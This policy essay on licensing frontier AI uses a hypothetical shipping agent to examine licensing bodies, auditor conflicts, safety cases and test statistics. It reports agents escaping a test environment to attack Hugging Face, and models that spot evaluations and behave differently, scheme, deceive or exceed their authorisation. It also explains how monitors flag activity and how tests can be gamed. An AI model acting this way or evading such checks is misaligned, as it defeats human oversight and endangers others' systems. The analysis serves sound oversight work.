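| Developer | Developer | Failed to screen fine-tuning or monitor for attacks | Yes, while the model stays on its servers |
| Model | Software firm, if fine-tuning makes a new model | Supplied a changed model without approval | Yes, but only with a second examination |
| Agent operator | Freight company | Let Porter run programs that nobody had approved | Yes, if the limits hold |

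The limits on an agent do not always hold. OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing METR's investigation, reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so either kind of license could have applied if it covered internal tests. But conditions on the agents' permissions would have been only as effective as the test environment's isolation.

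### Combining the licenses

In aviation, the manufacturer, the aircraft design, the airline and the pilot all need some form of approval. Jayapal's framework similarly combines a charter for the company with approval for its high-risk systems. The FRONTIER Act instead concentrates on developers and would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

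An agency that issued all three licenses would need a large staff, mainly because operators far outnumber developers. The figures below are invented, with one reviewer assumed to work 1,700 hours a year.

| What the agency reviews | Number a year | Hours each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 10 | 5,000 | 29 |
| Their new models | 60 | 2,000 | 71 |
| Fine-tuned versions of those models | 5,000 | 100 | 294 |
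| All agent operators | 50,000 | 20 | 588 |
| Only operators whose agents act unsupervised on other organizations' computers | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |

An agency would need about 980 people to review the developers, their models, every fine-tuned version and every operator, or about 110 if it left out the fine-tuned versions and most of the operators. The developer's license could cover part of what the smaller agency left out by making the developer responsible for fine-tuning on its own servers, but this would not cover fine-tuning done on published weights.

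The smaller design depends on keeping the last category narrow. Programmers already let agents run code for hours at a time, so if every agent that runs code needed a license, most of the 50,000 operators would again have to be licensed. Most of those programmers would be exempt if the requirement covered only agents that can act on other people's computers without approval.

Companies would also pay for overlapping reviews, and after an accident each firm could argue that another license holder was responsible. Congress could reduce such disputes by making each firm responsible for what it added. The developer would be responsible for the original model and for what happens on its servers, the software firm for its fine-tuning, and the freight company for Porter's permissions. The freight company could then use Porter to compare prices and draft emails without a license, but would need one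 before letting Porter run its own programs against a carrier's website.

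## Which body issues the license

A government body has to decide the license application, whichever of the three firms behind Porter needs to file it. American proposals would send it to a new independent commission, a small AI testing center in the Commerce Department, or the Energy Department. Other proposals would have the government license private firms to do the examining, and in 2023 some people hoped for an international body.

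The examiner has to find faults that the developer missed, keep the developer's secrets, and be willing to refuse a license to one of the richest companies in the world, and no existing office does all of this well.

### The testing center in Commerce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious place to start because it already tests frontier models. In May 2026 it reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it access to versions with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has some of the best technical people in Washington. But developers take part voluntarily, and nobody is legally required to act on its findings.

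The center is also very small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan from a government technology fund brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million, according to the think tank IFP. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that the British staff is more than three times the size of the center's, which suggests the center has around 30.

Pay also limits whom a public examiner can hire. IFP budgets about $195,000 in salary for each technical employee. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, and that many of its researchers gave up pay packages worth millions. They treat the job as a temporary period of public service, so the institute has to keep replacing them.

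IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present work and $84 million to do all of it. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. None of these figures includes licensing. An office that could refuse to license a model would also need inspectors, and lawyers to defend its refusals in court.

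The center's independence is a bigger problem than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Later that month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter about the halt to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By October the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

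The center had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department restricted their export. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. If the same people controlled a license, a developer would do better to spend its money on lobbying than on safety tests.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also reports the view that closeness to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. That may be true for an advisory body, but a licensing office must be able to refuse a company the president likes. In November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head.

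### A commission, the Energy Department or an international agency

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body in 2023, and Jayapal's charter authority would also be a new body. The usual American design is a commission whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms, so that a president cannot easily order them to approve one company's model and block another's. How far the Constitution allows that protection is a separate question. In recent years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had close to 3,000 employees and spent more than $900 million a year, mostly from fees on the companies it regulates.

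An AI commission could start much smaller, since only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, but it would take time to open. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, even though it inherited powers from seven older agencies. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double three times during a delay that long. Congress could save some time by giving a new commission the center's staff.

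The Energy Department runs 17 laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it already has cleared scientists, classified computers and long practice at keeping secrets. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the department run the tests. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving the Commerce center to Energy or another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth may be hard to combine with safety.

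The Department of Energy has a similar conflict of interest, because it works with AI companies on supercomputing and wants better AI for its own research. An earlier agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman and Marcus both supported an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Six days later, Pillsbury recounts, OpenAI proposed an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment. But national regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency could similarly check whether national licensing bodies meet a common standard, but Washington and Beijing seem unlikely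 to give foreign inspectors access to the weights of their best models.

| Body | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commission | None until it hires or inherits staff | Whatever Congress grants | Best on paper | At least a year to open | Fees, taxpayers or both |
| Commerce center | Strong, but only around 30 people | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Weak | Already testing | Taxpayers, about $15 million in 2026 |
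| Energy Department | Strong on weapons and computing | Best for classified work | Weak, since it also promotes AI | Has laboratories but needs a licensing office | Taxpayers |
| Licensed private evaluators | Can pay closer to industry salaries | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Weak if the developer picks them | Can grow quickly | Developers |
| International agency | Would borrow from national institutes | Worst | Depends on its largest members | Slowest | Member countries |

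In theory, the best of these options seems to be a commission that takes over the center's staff and can send classified work to the Department of Energy's laboratories. It would need an act of Congress and several times the center's budget.

### How regulatory markets would work

Private evaluators could ease the staffing problem because they can set their own salaries. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), gives the fullest account of how a government might use them. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

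Hadfield and Clark think governments are too slow to turn goals into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but if they set the rules, nobody answerable to voters decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have government set the goals and a new industry of private regulators work out how to meet them.

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents.
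2. Private regulators apply for licenses and show that their methods achieve it.
3. The law requires each covered company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its customers, monitors them and penalizes violations.
5. The government audits the regulators and takes away the licenses of those that miss the outcome.

Suppose the government wanted shipping agents to break into other companies' computers less than once in ten million bookings. One private regulator might build software that monitors Porter's activity in real time, while another might require a clerk to approve every program Porter writes. The freight company would choose whichever was cheaper or less annoying. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield specify that all the regulators would have to meet the public goal, so they would not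 compete on how well they met it.

The government therefore needs to notice when a regulator fails. It could do that for break-ins or fraud, which would produce plenty of cases to count, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a careless regulator approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, while a careful one approves only models with a 0.1% chance. If each regulator oversees 20 models, the careless one has an 82% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe and the careful one has a 98% chance, so after a year their records would probably look the same.

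For the most dangerous systems, the government would have to judge a private regulator by its methods instead of its results. That requires the kind of technical staff that regulatory markets were meant to make less necessary. Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets will not suit every circumstance, and they seem unsuited to these systems unless a public agency keeps the final decision.

### California and Illinois

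California has passed a much weaker version of the idea. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which will let the state recognize expert evaluators, and AB 1405, which regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law.

An early version of SB 813 was much closer to a regulatory market. It had the state attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Those bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Developers would have had good reason to seek a certificate, but victims would have found it harder to win in court if the certifier had been careless.

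Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their methods and qualifications. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and in doing so must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. No developer has to hire one of these organizations. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

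AB 1405 has more force because, from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, which would end that auditor's covered work in California. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for carrying out an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals what Congress appropriates for the federal center that tests the models.

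California does not require developers to undergo these audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 as preparation in case a later law does. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a year before California must open its auditor registry. The Illinois law will bring evaluators paying customers but will not give them the power to delay a release.

Congress may combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors. The National Law Review reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release.

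### When the examined firm pays

In Hadfield and Clark's model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. An evaluator that fails a model may lose the contract soon after, and other developers will hear about it. This pressure matters even if the evaluator isn't corrupt, as long as it resolves enough doubtful cases in its customer's favor.

Unusually good evidence on this comes from outside AI. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the real level was higher. The new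 arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

California adopted only some of these protections. SB 813 lets an evaluator accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the evaluator. The company therefore can't pay a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

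AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company while working on the audit, and from taking on an audit if they have an interest likely to impair their judgment. Earlier versions also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward. Now an auditor could start work at the developer days after finishing a report, provided they had not discussed the job during the audit.

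A licensing agency could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning evaluators itself, paying them from a pool that developers fund, and repeating a sample of their tests. The repeat tests would probably be less reliable for AI than for chimney emissions, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. They would cost much less than having the agency test everything.

Public examiners have financial conflicts too. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it might soon be $900 billion. A strict rule on shareholdings can therefore make a good candidate give up very large gains.

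### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on the manufacturers it regulates to do some of the certification work on new planes, because it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had authority to act for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. An FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The readings were wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

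The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated by mistake. Boeing had classified a delay that long as catastrophic in its own analysis. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with delegated authority reported undue pressure.

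A public examiner can also fail, by giving in to a company or believing its lies. The committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots would need, a decision the agency had kept for itself.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and requires the FAA to approve the employees who act on its behalf. A manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain critical design decisions to it. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganized system had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation.

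Licensed AI evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because they could work for several developers. The ratio of supervisors to examiners is a more worrying parallel. If 45 people could not keep track of what 1,500 examiners knew, a center with around 30 should be careful about how much it delegates. It could leave routine tests to private firms and have its own staff test anything new, such as the first model that can operate for a week without supervision.

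### Whether licenses protect the incumbents

An agency can also serve established companies by keeping out their competitors. Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues raise this objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that licensing could concentrate the market in companies that can afford to comply. They also doubt that regulators have the expertise or the agreed tests to decide which models deserve a license.

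A fixed application cost would burden small developers more than large ones. If an application costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. A large developer might therefore welcome a licensing rule despite the paperwork.

Size thresholds are the best answer to the objection that licensing costs too much. If a license is required only above 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in annual research spending, most startups will never need one. A company that reaches the threshold already spends so much on chips that another $10 million will rarely stop it. But small companies can build dangerous models too, so lawmakers who raise the threshold to help competition give up some safety.

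Scaling fees to company size helps small companies much less. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The company still has to pay for the trials, which usually cost far more. Similarly, if an AI agency waived its fee, a startup would still have to pay for the safety tests.

The government could cover that larger bill by running the required tests in its own laboratories and charging small developers little or nothing. Results would also be easier to compare, because every applicant would face the same examiners. However, the Commerce center could not do this on $15 million a year. If the laboratories had a backlog, the wait would hurt a startup more than a company with other products to sell.

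Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, raises an objection that would remain even if licenses cost less. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the licensing ideas of Anderljung and colleagues, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, just as nobody can for a computer. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would keep the best models from the public but not from the companies that built them. Howard thinks this would give a few people enormous power and give others a reason to seize it. He would regulate harmful uses and let many people study and use the models, so that society could learn to defend itself.

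Some of the concentration that Howard feared has happened without a license. In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave early access to selected organizations. A licensing agency could at least use a public rule to decide who got access, and could inspect how the company used the model internally. But this would only be an improvement if the agency were more independent than the Commerce center was in 2026. Under Howard's alternative, wide access to a model like Mythos would help attackers as well as defenders, and nobody could recall the copies if the attackers learned faster.

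## What an applicant must show

Commenting on the 2023 Senate framework, CSET noted that an agency can't license AI firms properly until someone defines the harms those firms must prevent. An applicant can then submit a file showing how it will prevent each harm. Large developers already write much of this down because California and the European Union require them to document how they handle their most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules in one document. Licensing would add an examiner with the power to reject an applicant's file.

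### The application file

The file would open with a description of the system, including the version of the weights, the computation used in training, the agent's tools and the people who can use it. The license covers only what the developer describes here, so the description also has to specify how far the system may change. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a file that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training using about a tenth of the original computation. The developer has to make its case again for larger changes. This is a workable test of which modifications are substantial, but it would miss a change like the small software firm's, which taught Porter never to give up, because fine-tuning of that kind takes very little computation.

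The applicant must next show the results of dangerous-capability tests. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Experts list ways the system or its users could cause a disaster, then design "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause one. For example, breaking into a practice network might stand in for breaking into a bank's network. The testers also train the model on examples of people succeeding at these tasks, because a model that is only asked to do them might refuse or hold back. If the model still fails after this training, it probably lacks the ability.

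The results determine what safeguards the applicant needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical".

To check the safeguards, testers pose as hostile users, or hide hostile instructions in material the agent will read, and count how often they succeed. The count depends heavily on how hard they try. Twenty testers may find no way through in a month, but thousands of users will try after release, and any one of them can publish what worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to turn safeguard tests into an estimate of the remaining risk that accounts for how the safeguards work together.

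All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights, since a thief could train away the model's refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable governments. An agency could require a higher level for a more dangerous model, though an applicant might be unable to reach the highest.

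The monitoring plan describes how the developer will notice trouble. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI adopted last August. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. If something looks wrong, automated investigators check the agent's actions for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 that the alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run a model. An hour is a long time for an agent like Porter, which could try thousands of passwords in a few minutes.

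An examiner would want proof that the monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the records of July's Hugging Face attack with its new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because the company already knew what the attack looked like. An incident in September is better evidence because nobody had staged it. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many incidents the monitors missed.

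The last item is the incident plan, which sets out who can stop the system, how quickly, and whom they must tell. OpenAI can halt its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Stopping Porter would be more disruptive because its customers have trucks on the road, so the plan should also explain how they could keep operating without it.

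The plan also has to define an incident. thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that an attempt should count even if a safeguard prevents it. That seems right for a licensed system, since otherwise its record would show no incidents until the safeguards failed.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

The developer must also explain why all these results make the system safe enough. This explanation is called a safety case. It begins with a claim, such as "Porter will not break into other companies' computers." The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and argues that if the smaller claims are true, the main claim is too. Buhl and colleagues add that a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. This assumption often matters more than the format, because it makes a gap in the evidence count against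 the developer.

Engineers turned to safety cases after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators had mostly checked whether companies followed design rules, which gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators now use safety cases to decide whether to license a facility. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does.

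A safety case can fail. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military plane that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. He wanted safety cases to focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case", the best argument that an AI system is dangerous, for the agency to read alongside the developer's safety case.

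A mild example of this kind of review already exists. During some of OpenAI's training runs, automated graders had accidentally seen the models' step-by-step reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI published evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, examined that evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed.

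Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments a developer can make into four categories. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions. If Porter ran on a model that fails every hacking exercise, its developer could rely on this argument alone. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause the harm, but the safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Eventually, developers might also use a deference argument, which relies on the assessment of an AI adviser that has itself earned trust.

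They expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improve. The best models seem to be past the inability stage for hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI currently relies on control during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company trains frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend. But Porter needs the internet to book a truck. Once an agent is deployed, the developer has to give up some of that control and rely more on trust, the argument with the weakest evidence.

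OpenAI has also endorsed safety cases, at least as a goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practices tasks and earns scores. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The documentation requirement would cover the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

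The guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the developer. They also call for written dissents, which an outside examiner would probably find more useful than the approvals. thezvi calls the document a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that a developer who works through a list of known risks may miss risks that aren't on it.

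Specialists in older industries have also criticized the safety cases that AI researchers have written so far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) questions the foundations of those cases. Its own case study deals with a model that only appears to share its developer's aims and could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the developer wants to argue that Porter can be trusted. It runs Porter on *n* practice jobs, and Porter never breaks into anything. If Porter's true rate of break-ins is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

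(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that Porter breaks in on fewer than 1 job in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. If each trial takes eight hours, the total is 240,000 agent-hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Agent-hours at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,400 |
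| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 240 million |

One agent would need 27 years to finish 240,000 hours of work, but a thousand running in parallel would need only ten days. Checking the results would take longer. At ten minutes per record, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about three years, to review 30,000 records. A single break-in would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A developer that retrained the model to fix the problem would have to start again.

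Even then, the result might not satisfy the public. If Porter's developer has customers who run a million jobs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow 100 break-ins a day.

The arithmetic also requires the trials to be independent, like coin tosses, but they aren't, because every trial uses the same weights and the testers will probably write a few hundred situations and run each one many times. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of runs of each situation and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. If the testers run 300 situations 100 times each and *r* is 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as only about 600 independent ones, and the developer has shown only that the rate is below roughly 1 in 200. Running the same situations more times would barely lower that limit.

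Deployment also differs from the tests. Clymer and colleagues distinguish two ways. The agent's surroundings may change, for instance because users try much harder than testers did to make it misbehave. Or an input too rare to appear in testing may appear among millions of real jobs and trigger terrible behavior. Surroundings matter a great deal for agents. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of them the environment had allowed the agent's out-of-bounds action to take effect. Tests in a secure laboratory therefore reveal little about deployment in an office with weaker security, such as one where passwords are stored in a shared folder.

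### A short safety case for Porter

Most applicants would rather combine several weaker results than run 30,000 independent trials. Suppose Porter's developer claims that, over the next 12 months, Porter will enter another organization's computers without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs for the freight company. The evidence below is invented.

| Part of the case | Developer's argument and evidence | Where an examiner would attack |
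|---|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, on the developer's servers. Any change to the weights, tools or permissions requires a new case. | The freight company can change the permissions in a minute, and the developer may not notice. |
| Porter seldom tries | It made no attempt in 300 ordinary jobs, so it tries in at most 1% of jobs. | Few of those jobs put a cheap rate behind a login page. |
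| A network filter stops most attempts | It blocked all 30 attempts that testers staged, so at most 10% get through. | The filter has to let Porter reach carriers' websites, and the login pages are on those websites. |
| A monitor stops most attempts | It stopped all 150 attempts that testers staged, so it misses at most 2%. | The testers copied known attacks, and a new one might look like ordinary work. |
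| Conclusion | A break-in needs all three to go wrong: 1% × 10% × 2% is 1 in 50,000. | The multiplication works only if the filter and the monitor fail independently. |

With only 480 trials, the developer appears to have done five times better than its claim, but this conclusion is the weakest part of the case. If Porter guesses a carrier's password slowly, on a page it is allowed to visit, the filter will let it through and the monitor may classify it as a normal login. If every attempt that gets past the monitor also gets past the filter, the filter adds nothing and the rate is 1% × 2%, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. Each of the three percentages also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%.

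The developer could answer some of this by testing the filter and the monitor together against attackers who know how both work. It could also add the rule that a clerk must approve any program Porter writes, which an inspector could check without statistics.

Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for its own future models and notes that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Its researchers think a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. They aim instead for an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

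### When the model knows it is a test

The examiner also worries that Porter may have known those 300 ordinary jobs weren't real. A practice job can have telltale signs, such as a carrier with no other customers or a password that is suspiciously easy to find.

In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Models have improved a great deal since then and are unlikely to have become worse at recognizing tests.

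Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove or add such thoughts, it acted covertly more often without them. So some of the improvement was probably due to the model recognizing the tests.

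This can undermine a passing result. Suppose Porter recognizes 90% of its 30,000 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 show how it acts when it thinks the job is real, so the developer has shown a rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If Porter recognizes every trial, its clean record is almost no evidence that it is trustworthy. The worst case is scheming, in which a system hides its abilities and aims while pursuing its own goals. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) introduces an early attempt, made with the UK's AI Safety Institute and others, to work out what evidence could rule out scheming.

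A failing result is more reliable than a passing one, although a model may take extra liberties because it treats everything in the test as unreal. Tests still catch bad behavior. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after finding in its own tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorized.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognize tests and to set levels of recognition that would block a training run. A licensing agency could adopt the same rule for applications. It would have to check how developers met the rule, because a developer could train a model to stop mentioning tests without making it any less likely to notice them. A better remedy is to build tests from records of real jobs, which are harder for a model to tell apart from new jobs. The agency could also rely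 more on control arguments, which depend on restrictions that work whether or not the agent knows it is being watched. But a model that recognizes a test of those restrictions might hide how it would get past them.

### Whether the agency can set a number

Reactor regulators do have numerical safety targets. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC has a similar goal for cancer deaths. In practice, engineers mostly work with a simpler target, that a reactor's core should be seriously damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

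They estimate that figure by listing the ways a core could overheat and combining the failure rates of the pumps, valves and generators, which they know from decades of records. The estimates are still rough. By 2024 the world's power reactors had operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though this average mixes very different designs and countries. The NRC treats its numbers as goals and does not grant or refuse a license on them alone.

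Researchers have suggested similar numbers for AI. In their sample file, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more, each year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance of catastrophe while a system is deployed. For a one-year deployment, that limit is 10,000 times looser, for a disaster of roughly the same scale. Both groups offer their figures only as illustrations, so the figures would be little help to a legislator choosing a limit.

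Nobody has an accepted way to show that a general agent meets either limit. A model's weights can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, as a reactor can, and nobody can list everything that an agent with a browser might do. Developers also replace their models every few months, too soon for any of them to build a long safety record. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that none reported everything needed to estimate how often agents complete a job, stop safely, keep going or escape their limits. In September OpenAI released six reports of misbehavior by its models but warned that they were not evidence of how often such behavior occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

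Expert judgment can't settle the number either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says expert opinion "varies greatly" on how likely AI systems are to end up operating outside anyone's control, where people could regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. An applicant could therefore find a respectable expert to support almost any figure.

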